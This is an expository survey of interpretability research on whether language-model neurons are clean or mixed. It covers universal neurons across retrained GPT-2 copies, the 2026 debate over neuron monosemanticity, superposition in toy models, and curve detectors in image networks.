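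## Do the same clean neurons appear when a model is trained again?

Two copies of a network that differ only in their random seed start training from different weights, so comparing them is a way to test whether chance decides which features get their own neurons. A Stanford group published five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, trained from different seeds. Gurnee and colleagues compared the neurons of these copies in the same 2024 study that named prediction and entropy neurons.

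### Matching neurons across five copies

The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so the researchers first had to match neurons across the five copies of GPT-2 medium. They ran all five on the same 100 million tokens of varied text. For each neuron in one copy, they computed the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in the other four copies, and kept the highest value from each. A correlation of 1 means two neurons' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

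The highest of 98,304 correlations will be above zero by luck alone, so the researchers also needed a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer by a random matrix, which roughly rotates the layer and turns every unit into a random mixture of neurons. If nothing were special about the neurons' own axes, these mixtures would match just as well as the neurons do. The score for a neuron is its excess correlation:

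excess correlation = average over the four copies of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures)

Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four copies have correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, and the best mixture reaches 0.2 each time. Its excess correlation is 0.65. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they admit this cut-off has no principled basis.

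Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, about 1.3 per cent. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a close match in one copy usually had one in all of them, mostly at a similar depth.

The higher share in GPT-2 small is hard to explain. The researchers suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, and GPT-2 small does have more than GPT-2 medium even in absolute number, about 1,530. But Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small and only about 460 universal neurons. Pythia-160M also differs from GPT-2 small in its training text, its use of dropout and how it represents position, but GPT-2 medium matches GPT-2 small in all three and still has a low share.

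### How universal neurons differ from the rest

Universal neurons usually have larger weights than other neurons in the same layer, which is a sign of importance in a model trained with weight decay. They also have strongly negative biases and fire less often.

Universal neurons, which reappear when a model is trained again, usually have a negative input just before the nonlinear function and occasionally a very positive one. This gives the input high skewness and kurtosis, as we'd expect if each neuron responds to one rare feature. The input to other neurons has about the skewness and kurtosis of a normal distribution, which is consistent with a sum of many small, unrelated contributions.

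The low firing rate is consistent with the idea that frequent features get their own neurons, because a mixed neuron fires whenever any of its features is present. A neuron shared by five independent features, each active on 1 per cent of tokens, fires on about 5 per cent of tokens. A neuron dedicated to a feature active on 2 per cent of tokens fires less often, even though its feature is twice as common as any of those five.

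The neurons that fire most often are rarely universal. Almost all of them have input and output vectors that point in nearly opposite directions, and most are in the first quarter of the network. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the results they don't fully understand.

### The families

The researchers inspected many universal neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort them. Each test labels every token with a yes or no, such as whether the token is all capitals, and measures how much of a neuron's variance the label explains:

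variance explained = 1 − (average variance within the yes and no groups, weighted by their size) / (total variance)

Suppose 5 per cent of tokens follow a comma. A neuron's activation averages 2 on these tokens, with a variance of 0.2, and 0 on the others, with a variance of 0.05. The variance within the groups is then 0.058 and the total variance is 0.248, so whether a token follows a comma explains 77 per cent of the variance.

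The most common neurons fire when the current token is a particular word or piece of a word. They are mainly in the first two layers, and there are often several for one token. For example, the researchers compared activations on "an" as a word, at the start of "anagram" and in the middle of "Gigantism", and some near-duplicate neurons responded differently to these cases. The researchers suggest that the model uses such neurons to extend its embedding, since the token's own vector may not have room for all the useful information about it.

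For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a universal neuron fires most strongly on the letter's own token and less strongly on tokens that begin with that letter. The activity of another group of universal neurons depends on the previous token. One of them fires almost exactly when that token contains a comma, and most of the others in the group are in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers.

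Position neurons, which are in the first few layers, fire according to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. Gurnee and colleagues found them surprising because GPT-2 already adds a learned vector for each position at the start of the network, and training could have put the same information in those vectors.

Syntax neurons respond to grammatical properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and occur at all depths. Context neurons respond to topics or kinds of text. One fires in medical writing, and three others each fire on places in a single region (Canada, Japan or Latin America). The researchers had no good automatic labels for topics, so they probably missed many context neurons. Almost all universal neurons in the late layers are prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

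Some neurons switch off attention heads. A head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can attend to, and heads often put almost all of it on the first token of the text. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, the first token contributes a vector about 19 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the stream. If a neuron raises a head's weight on the first token from 0.6 to 0.9, the weight left for other tokens falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and the head's output shrinks to about a quarter of its size. When the researchers removed one layer-4 neuron's contribution to the input of a head in layer 5, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

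Gurnee and colleagues say that some universal neurons switch off attention heads or adjust the model's confidence. But they identified these neurons by their weights, and all their examples of head-switching neurons come from a single copy of GPT-2 medium. The evidence that these neurons recur across training runs is therefore weaker than it is for the neurons they matched by activation.

### Several neurons for one feature

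Many features have more than one universal neuron. GPT-2 medium has 105 neurons that fire on the first token of a text, which seems wasteful because one neuron with a longer output vector could do the same. One explanation the researchers offer is that weight decay favors spreading a computation over several neurons. For ReLU neurons, however, this advantage disappears if the input weights can change too. Two identical neurons with input and output vectors of length 1 have a total squared length of 4. A single neuron whose vectors point in the same directions but have length √2 adds the same amount to the residual stream, and its total squared length is also 4.

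Very few of the apparent duplicates had nearly identical weights, which supports two of the researchers' other explanations. The neurons may act as an ensemble, as the researchers suggest for prediction neurons. Or they may all respond to the same common feature while each also responds to different rare ones, which would make them mixed neurons that look clean.

Neurons for the same general feature may also handle different parts of it. When a language model had to give antonyms in several languages, Arora and colleagues found multiple neurons that each perfectly separated Arabic from the other languages. Automatically generated descriptions linked one to Arabic grammatical forms and another to question words. No single neuron controlled the output language.

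### When universal neurons form and what they do

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, studied the five copies of GPT-2 small at three points in training. These were after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, or 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through. They used 5 million tokens and compared one copy with each of the others separately instead of averaging over all four. The share of universal neurons depended much more on the cut-off than on the stage of training:

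| Cut-off for excess correlation | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Most of the growth had therefore happened before the first measurement, so the study can't show when in the first quarter of training these neurons formed, or in what order.

More than 80 per cent of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share was above 90 per cent in the last two layers and lowest in the layers just before the middle. So at most about a third of the universal neurons at 200,000 steps were new. Some of the turnover may come from the cut-off, since a neuron that moves from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as lost.

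Nandan and colleagues then set the outputs of universal neurons to zero, which substantially changed the model's predicted probabilities and raised the loss. Doing the same to non-universal neurons had very little effect. Taken at face value, this means that about 5 per cent of the neurons account for most of the neurons' effect on the model's predictions.

The comparison is doubtful, however. The paper describes the control as ablating all non-universal neurons, or about 94 per cent of the model's MLP neurons. GPT-2 small is very unlikely to predict text almost as well without them, particularly since they fire more often than universal neurons. The control may have been a smaller sample, but the paper gives no size for it. The result for universal neurons doesn't depend on the control, but without a reliable control we can't tell whether they matter more than an equal number of other neurons.

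Ablating universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. This may be because single-token neurons are concentrated in the first two layers, and every later layer depends on them for information about the current token. But Nandan and colleagues didn't ablate each family of neurons separately, so this explanation is a guess.

### Which explanations fit which families

The table compares each family with the proposed reasons for clean neurons. "Yes" means the explanation predicts a clean neuron that recurs across copies, and "weak" means it gives some reason to expect one. The entries for gates and output roles are judgements based on what the neurons do, not experimental results.

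| Family | Importance | Frequency | Need for a gate | Output role | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | Not measured | Not measured | Weak | No | No |
| Letters | Not measured | Not measured | Weak | No | Perhaps, for the 8 missing letters |
| Previous token | Not measured | Not measured | Weak | No | No |
| Position | Not measured | Not measured | Weak | No | No |
| Syntax | Not measured | Not measured | Yes | No | No |
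| Context | Single examples only | Not measured | Yes | No | No |
| Promoting or suppressing tokens | Not measured | Not measured | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adjusting confidence | Yes, from large weights | Not measured | Weak | Yes | Untested |
| Switching off attention heads | Not measured | Not measured | Yes | No | Untested |

The gate explanation doesn't easily account for the early families, because the current token, its position and the previous token can all reach later layers without an MLP neuron. A gate could still help by cleaning up the reading. Token vectors overlap, so a reading for "on" also picks up a little of other tokens, and a neuron with a negative bias removes these small false readings. But this applies to every token, so it doesn't explain why only some have universal neurons.

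Having an output role explains the late families of neurons well, but it doesn't explain the early ones. The neurons that switch off attention heads also have a definite effect, but on a head rather than on the logits. They might be covered by a broader explanation, not yet tested, that a neuron is clean because whatever reads it can't filter out its errors. Attention to the first token changes a head's output directly, so a stray activation would weaken the head in the wrong place.

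The large weights of universal neurons and the effects of ablating them give some evidence that these neurons, as a group, represent important features, but neither result is broken down by family. The only measurements for a context feature are the ablations of the French neuron in Pythia models, which had much less effect in the largest model than in the smallest. Large weights also don't show that a neuron represents a single important feature, because a neuron serving three moderately useful features could have large weights too.

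There is no direct evidence for or against frequency as an explanation, although it would be easy to test for single tokens. The test would count how often each token occurs and check whether common tokens are more likely to have universal neurons. If some equally common tokens have universal neurons and others don't, that variation would show how much frequency leaves for the other explanations to account for.

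Chance explains little in the table partly because the researchers kept only neurons that recurred, which excluded any that vary from seed to seed. The effects of chance are more likely to be found among the 96 to 99 per cent of neurons without a close match, some of which may be clean neurons for features that happened to get their own neuron in only one copy. The eight letters without a universal neuron could be examples, if some copies have a neuron for "q" and others don't. The toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues show that training settings can also change how many clean neurons form, but comparing the five copies can't reveal this because they share the same settings.

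### A neuron can recur and still be mixed

Recurrence would be a good sign of a clean neuron if copies mixed features at random, but mixed neurons can also recur if copies mix the same features. Suppose a neuron in one copy responds equally to two independent features, A and B. If the closest neuron in another copy responds equally to A and C, the correlation between the two neurons is only 0.5, and subtracting the baseline takes it below the cut-off. If the closest neuron also responds equally to A and B, the correlation is 1, and the neuron counts as universal even though it mixes two features.

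Dravid and colleagues assume that the mixing is random. In their model, two neurons dominated by the same feature have a correlation of

s / (1 + s)

when each gets s times as much of its variance from that feature as from everything else. The formula gives 0.5 for s = 1 and 0.9 for s = 9, so a closer match means a cleaner neuron. It holds only if the remaining features differ between the two models.

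In toy models, the same clean neurons often don't appear when a model is trained again. Elhage and colleagues suggested that mixed neurons could be detected by comparing models, but pointed out that this works only if features are grouped at random. In their toy models, correlations between features strongly influenced which ones shared dimensions. For example, features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions. When the researchers squeezed three pairs of features into two dimensions, and the members of each pair always occurred together, the members lay side by side. As density rose, the pairs merged one after another into single directions. All three pairs were separate below a density of about 0.05, and all three had merged between 0.25 and 0.5.

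These correlations depend on the data and not on the seed, so training favours grouping the same features in every copy. A neuron for two properties that always go together could therefore recur in every run. It is uncertain how far this applies to GPT-2, because these toy models have no privileged basis and only a few features. In real text, a rare feature has a huge number of possible partners that never occur with it, and two copies would seldom group it with the same one unless something else favoured that pairing. The risk of the same grouping recurring is probably greatest for features with a few unusually strong correlations.

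There is also some direct evidence that recurring neurons are cleaner than others. Dravid and colleagues matched neurons between model families, such as Pythia and OPT, by finding pairs that were each other's best match on about 10 million tokens. When they shuffled the token positions in one model, only 20 to 100 pairs remained, so chance accounts for few of the matches. As the Pythia models grew, the effects of matched neurons on the vocabulary became more concentrated on a few tokens, while those of unmatched neurons stayed spread out. Larger models also had more matched neurons for code and mathematics, although all the Pythia models trained on the same mixture of text.

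The researchers took a matched neuron from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters that seemed to respond to JavaScript. They ranked functions in six programming languages by the neuron's average activation and selected code from the top of the list, in an amount equal to the JavaScript in the collection. The selection was almost entirely JavaScript, with a score of 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron from the same layer had also seemed to respond to JavaScript, but its selection included a lot of PHP and scored 0.09, hardly better than a random selection's 0.06. The test compares only one neuron of each kind, and a collection of code can't show whether the matched neuron also fires on something other than code.

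### A feature can recur without its neuron

A feature without a universal neuron may still be present in the other copies. One copy may give French its own neuron while another keeps French separate from all other features but spreads it over several neurons. If the second copy spreads French evenly over four neurons, each of which also carries equal amounts of three other independent features, the highest correlation between any of its neurons and the French neuron is 0.5. With 16 neurons that each carry 16 features, it is 0.25. Neurons like those in GPT-2, whose activations rarely fall much below zero, can't represent features in exactly this way, but they can still spread a feature over several neurons.

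Something like this happens in the residual stream. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy of the small model Pythia-70m to read other copies trained from different seeds. Depending on the part of the model, between 0 and 8 per cent of the autoencoder's features had a correlation above 0.5 with their counterparts in another copy. After a rotation that lined up the two streams, 15 to 51 per cent did. The result shows that features can recur as directions, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in MLP layers, which, unlike the residual stream, have a privileged basis.

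The tools for finding feature directions also depend on chance, which makes it hard to say which directions should recur. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. Only 30 per cent of the features were common to the different seeds. If a feature found in one copy of GPT-2 is missing from another, the difference could therefore come from the autoencoder.

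Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that don't recur lie in small groups of dimensions that do, so they aren't simply noise. Each autoencoder divides up such a group differently. Individually, these features have little effect on what the model does. Some of what a network represents may therefore have no single direction to match, let alone a neuron.

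So whether two copies have learned the same thing depends on the test. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that a pair of networks can pass one test of similarity and fail a stricter one. Many common methods compare only the distances between inputs in activation space. Rotating a layer leaves these distances unchanged, so two copies can match perfectly on them without having a single neuron in common.

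Gurnee and colleagues took the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does. The low share doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a neuron with no counterpart in another copy may still be a good unit for explaining its own model. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP neurons are as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, which is evidence that many such neurons are good units.

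## Do most features really share neurons in today's language models?

In 2023, most interpretability researchers thought that single neurons in language models were too mixed to be worth studying, and two sets of scores from that year supported this view. One came from an OpenAI project that Cammarata started. GPT-4 read passages on which a GPT-2 XL neuron fired and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some passages, and the score compared these predictions with the real activations. Cammarata puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7 per cent by the project's most generous measure, which mixed each neuron's strongest passages with random ones. A neuron counted as interpretable if it scored above 0.7, which means that the explanation accounted for roughly half of the variance.

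The other score came from *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic study of a language model with one block and 512 neurons. A person rated neurons and sparse autoencoder features out of 14, with points for confidence in an explanation, how well it fitted the activations and the promoted tokens, and how specific it was. The median neuron scored 0, because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12.

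Both scores depend on the tools as well as the neurons. A perfectly clean neuron gets a low score if GPT-4 explains or simulates it badly. The models were also small and old. Still, the score of 0 is some evidence against the idea that a direct path to the output keeps neurons clean, since every neuron in a one-block model has such a path. Perhaps 512 neurons were far too few for each feature to have its own.

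### Neurons as parts of circuits

Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small set of units that produces it. Many of them built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, on the assumption that circuits made of neurons would be too large to read. Arora and colleagues tested this assumption in their verb-agreement experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. Their measure was the gap between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. They scored each circuit in two ways:

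faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit working − gap with nothing working) / (gap in the full model − gap with nothing working)

completeness = (gap with everything except the circuit working − gap with nothing working) / (gap in the full model − gap with nothing working)

Units that are switched off stay at their average activation. Suppose the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with every unit switched off, 3.8 with only the circuit on, and 0.2 with only the circuit switched off. Faithfulness is then 3.8/4 = 0.95, and completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

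Nobody can test every possible set of neurons, so the researchers estimated each neuron's effect on the gap and kept the neurons with the highest estimates. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages a neuron's influence along a path between two versions of the sentence, and it is noisy in deep models. With this method, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. The researchers then switched to RelP, which treats the attention weights, the normalisation's divisor and the sigmoid part of each activation function as constants for each sentence, so that one backward pass gives all the estimates. With RelP, the neuron circuits were about as small as the autoencoder circuits. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect scores.

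Neurons also have an advantage that circuit size doesn't reflect. A sparse autoencoder only approximates a layer's activations, and whatever it misses goes into an error term that nobody can interpret, while a circuit of neurons has no error term.

The result shows that a decision can depend on few neurons, but it is much weaker evidence about how many features each neuron serves. One of the 200 neurons could also fire on chess commentary without making the circuit larger, because sentences about parents and athletes don't involve chess. The researchers also studied a two-step question, from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the state, and changing their activations changed the answer. This is better evidence that the neurons are interpretable, though it covers only one task.

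### One main job per pole

Cammarata makes the boldest claim, though he co-wrote the 2020 paper *Zoom In*, which helped establish the older view. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so had two related jobs, and Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations, but these samples were small.

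He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the percentages a rough guide. He included an overall figure partly because early reviewers felt lost without one, but he thinks the reasons features share a neuron matter more.

His answer is a process he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, and during training it comes to detect related things, then things related to those, the way a tree branch grows smaller branches. One neuron began by detecting "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the two ends of this chain would conclude that the neuron mixes a spelling pattern with a phrase about home repairs. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, gives a longer chain in which a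 neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to detect other yellow things, then round things, then dogs in flower fields, and eventually broccoli.

Superposition could also produce a neuron that fires on dogs and broccoli, but the two would share it because they rarely occur together. Nearly any other feature that rarely occurs with dogs could have taken broccoli's place, so knowing one of the neuron's features would tell you almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalization, each new feature is close to one the neuron already has, so someone who knows the root feature can often make sense of the rest.

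The toy models contain something like both processes. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions, while features that always occurred together merged into one direction when the model lacked room to keep them separate. The step from "iy" to "diy" resembles a merger, because "iy" is present whenever "diy" is. The step from "diy" to "do it yourself" doesn't, because the phrase and the letters have no reason to appear together. But "diy" and "do it yourself" have similar continuations, and the copying models can't show the effect of that because each of their features has its own output.

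People can connect almost any two concepts in three or four steps if they try, so a chain that someone works out after seeing a neuron's passages is weak evidence for the idea. Watching the neuron acquire its features one by one during training gives much better evidence, and Cammarata says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked. A useful control would be to mix passages from two randomly chosen neurons and check how often the same judge finds a chain between them.

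### Few strong activations, short descriptions

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed the essay with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each block of the model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' activations to zero at every token, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

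They then asked what the strong activations do. For a sample of each neuron's firings, they traced which earlier parts of the model drove the neuron and which later parts used its output, then grouped firings with similar traces into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. The rest had only a few important modes. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes.

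Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used them to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy.
- A model guessed the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers put the guesses in place of the real values. This undid 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that any such replacement could undo.
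- Agents wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last two tests are demanding. The 95 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that knows a neuron fires on Colorado only has to recognise Colorado among random passages. None of the tests requires a neuron to do just one thing, since a description can list two unrelated functions and predict both. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important firings have a small number of functions that a short text can cover.

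The zeroing result is also compatible with superposition. In the toy models, features share neurons when they are rarely active, so a network in superposition should have few features active at a time. Both sides would therefore expect only a small share of a layer's neurons to matter for each token. On average, an expert neuron is among the strongest 7.8 per cent on 7.8 per cent of the tokens that its expert receives, so it could respond to several rare features.

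### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap answered three old objections to studying neurons: that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that the same concept looks different from one layer to the next, and that many neurons are involved in recalling a single fact. Most earlier studies examined what makes a neuron fire, while Shone and Dunlap examined what its output vector contributes.

Because multiplying this vector by the unembedding misses the effects of later layers, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out concepts at intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to get a single matrix for each layer. Applying this matrix to a neuron's output vector shows which tokens the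 vector tends to promote. They also found that some positions add a lot of noise, and built an improved version that mostly discards them.

In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can add a single concept even if its inputs look mixed, as the neuron that adds "John" does. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) published automatic descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including this one. These scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. But a description of what makes this neuron fire has to cover both password crackers and Gospels, and the word that connects them, "John", may not appear in the text until after the neuron has fired.

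On the other two objections, neuron outputs kept roughly the same meaning when the researchers moved them to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. Their follow-up post shows that the output view has practical uses, since neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than Shone and Dunlap's comparison classifiers, which learned from labelled examples.

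The 1 per cent figure seems to conflict with the findings of Avrahamy and colleagues, who found several separate groups of tokens in the output vectors of randomly chosen neurons. Some of the conflict may come from different ideas of what counts as "unrelated". If a vector promotes "doctor", "hospital" and "pills", one method would count three groups of tokens where the other would count one concept. Nobody has run both methods on the same neurons.

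### Larger models need more neurons per token

The zeroing experiment covered one model, and a reply appeared within three weeks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a version of the experiment on 23 open models, 17 of them dense (with an ordinary MLP in each block) and six with a mixture of experts. It allowed loss to rise by at most 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep at every token to stay within that limit.

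In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed at each token rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
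| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This doesn't refute the claim that each pole has one main job, because a larger model may recognise more about each token and usually has more layers in which to do so. But this weakens the hope that clean neurons would make a whole model easy to read, since 286,000 of them per token would still be far too many for a person to follow.

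The shares are harder to reconcile with very specific neurons. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the average neuron belongs to the needed set on about a fifth of all tokens. A neuron that detected only Colorado would be in it far less often. So either many neurons do something very common, or many do different things on different tokens, or the method keeps neurons it could have dropped. The last probably explains at least part of the figure, because the method keeps the strongest activations whether or not they affect the prediction. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their effect and needed about 200, but only for a single choice between two verb forms.

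The reply also questions how far the mixture-of-experts result applies to other models. In the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, one expert processes every token, and they left it intact. When that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12 per cent, still well below the 21.5 per cent in the largest Gemma 3 model.

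Experts can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly numbers to one expert, the strongest activations of every neuron in that expert will be on numbers, whatever the neuron does. To check for this, inneratom-ai measured how few distinct tokens accounted for a neuron's strongest activations. Expert neurons looked selective on this measure, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. inneratom-ai then replaced the router's groups with groups from k-means, a standard method that sorts items by similarity. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective on those groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This check hasn't been repeated on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

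### Which texts?

In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts most of the Goodfire results but asks which texts they rest on. Interpretability is partly meant to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, where a description that works on familiar text may fail. testingthewaters would like the tests to include text such as gibberish, malicious prompts, system prompts, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. The post also suggests judging an explanation by whether it helps predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

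The post reports no experiments, but the concern has a precedent in a BERT neuron that seemed to respond to song titles in one set of sentences and historical events in another. The concern applies most to the claim that a neuron has no other function, because any sample can easily miss a rare second one. The text that agents wrote to make neurons fire harder partly addresses this, since it goes beyond existing text. But agents who start from a description of a neuron will mostly explore the function they already know about.

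### One thing or several?

Much of the disagreement comes from how people count a neuron's jobs. The words "tornado" and "Colorado" end in the same three letters, and Colorado has tornadoes, so the neuron that fires on both could have one job with an offshoot or two jobs. Cammarata says that the share of neurons with one job depends on such choices, such as whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still gives the standard account, in which superposition makes neurons respond to several concepts. But it describes these concepts as appearing unrelated "from a human perspective", and says that a concept can matter to a model without making sense to people. If so, a neuron could respond to a single concept that the model uses, even if every person who examined it saw several.

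Weak activations matter as well. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected to him. In his experience, weak activations are more often for related topics than unrelated ones. Ignoring them is reasonable if they hardly affect the model, and the best evidence for that is the small rise in loss from zeroing them. But a rise of 2.9 per cent is not negligible, since removing normalisation from GPT-2 Medium, along with all its confidence adjustment, raised the loss by less than 1 per cent.

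Judging a neuron by its outputs usually makes it look cleaner. Cammarata's tools listed "unrelated jobs" for the *Titanic* neuron, but they looked only at the text before each token, so they missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. *Darkness Visible* reports a much less favourable result for the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, with 27 neurons that a person can read individually and about 3,040 others classed as entangled. The paper defines readable neurons by their routing role, and GPT-2 is an old model without gated neurons, so it is hard to say how much of the difference from Cammarata's 90 per cent is due to the network.

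Counting poles separately also has a large effect. Suppose a gated neuron promotes cooking words when its activation is positive and legal terms when it is negative. An audit of poles would count two clean units, but under the older definition this is one polysemantic neuron. It is also the opposite pair from the toy models, the simplest form of superposition. The choice of counting method doesn't matter for some neurons, such as the "John" neuron, because they fire strongly with only one sign.

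The results therefore differ in how easily a neuron with two unrelated features could pass:

| Evidence | What it measures | Could a neuron with two unrelated features pass? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 scores | How well a short explanation predicts activations | Only if the explanation covers both |
| Arora and colleagues | How few neurons a decision needs | Yes |
| Cammarata | How many jobs each pole has | Yes, with one feature on each pole |
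| Tigges and colleagues, zeroing | How much weak activations matter | Yes |
| Tigges and colleagues, descriptions | How well a description predicts strong activations | Yes, if the description covers both |
| Shone and Dunlap | Whether a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | Yes, if both lead to the same output |

### Clean neurons and crowded features

The 2026 results make it likely that most neurons in current language models have one main role, or a few, when they fire strongly, but they leave open whether most features share neurons. Suppose 900 of a layer's 1,000 neurons represent one feature each, and the other 100 represent 2,000 rare features in overlapping combinations. Then 90 per cent of the neurons would serve a single feature, yet 2,000 of the 2,900 features, or 69 per cent, would share neurons.

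To rule this out, researchers need to count features as well as neurons. Linsefors cites one such count as a reason to doubt that MLP neurons are in superposition. Goodfire's VPD method, which splits a model's weights into separate components, yielded fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. She also argues that superposition throughout a model would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably isn't worth the resources it would take. Her claim is limited to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with spare neurons doesn't need to compress anything.

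The count is useful but may be too low. A method can find components only when they are in use, so it can miss rare features, which are the most likely to share neurons. For example, sparse autoencoders had no dedicated feature for many London boroughs, even though Claude could name them all. The toy network that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons also shows that training can find shared gates, at least under a loss that punishes large errors heavily.

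Retraining a model from a different random seed could distinguish between the two explanations for neurons that fire on several features. If those features could be swapped for others with little effect, another seed should usually produce different combinations. If the neuron learned one feature first and then extended to related ones, a retrained model that has a neuron for "iy" should have a fair chance of extending it to "diy" as well. A labelling study announced by inneratom-ai will test the 90 per cent figure directly.

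## Why are neurons in image models easier to read than those in language models?

Researchers came to expect readable neurons from studying image models, especially InceptionV1. Google researchers built this network, also called GoogLeNet, in 2014 to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It has only about seven thousand neurons, so a small team could study it closely. Many neurons in its early layers detect an edge or a curve at one particular angle, and nobody found neurons this easy to read in the language models of the following years. One explanation is that pictures contain fewer features than text does, and each feature appears more often. The networks also differ in design, and people can judge a picture faster than a passage of text.

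### One detector at every position

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, and each of its layers has a grid of positions that each cover a patch of the image. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* explains that the same neurons run on every patch. One neuron's activations across the grid make up a channel. The layer mixed3b has a 28 by 28 grid and 480 channels, so a neuron for one kind of curve produces 784 activations for each photograph. Researchers count the channel as one neuron because all 784 activations come from the same weights.

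Reusing the same weights at every position makes sense because a curve can appear anywhere in a photograph. A convolution that covers a 5-by-5 block of positions connects one channel to another with 25 weights. If each of the 784 positions had its own weights, the same connection would need 19,600, and the network would have to learn each curve 784 times.

Reusing weights across positions can't be what makes image neurons easier to read, because a transformer's MLP layers also apply the same weights at every token position. So in both kinds of network, the relevant density is how often a feature is present at a position.

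### Curves, cats and cars

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of curve detectors in mixed3b. Each fires on curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations. Images optimised to make one of these neurons fire contained curves. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started firing.

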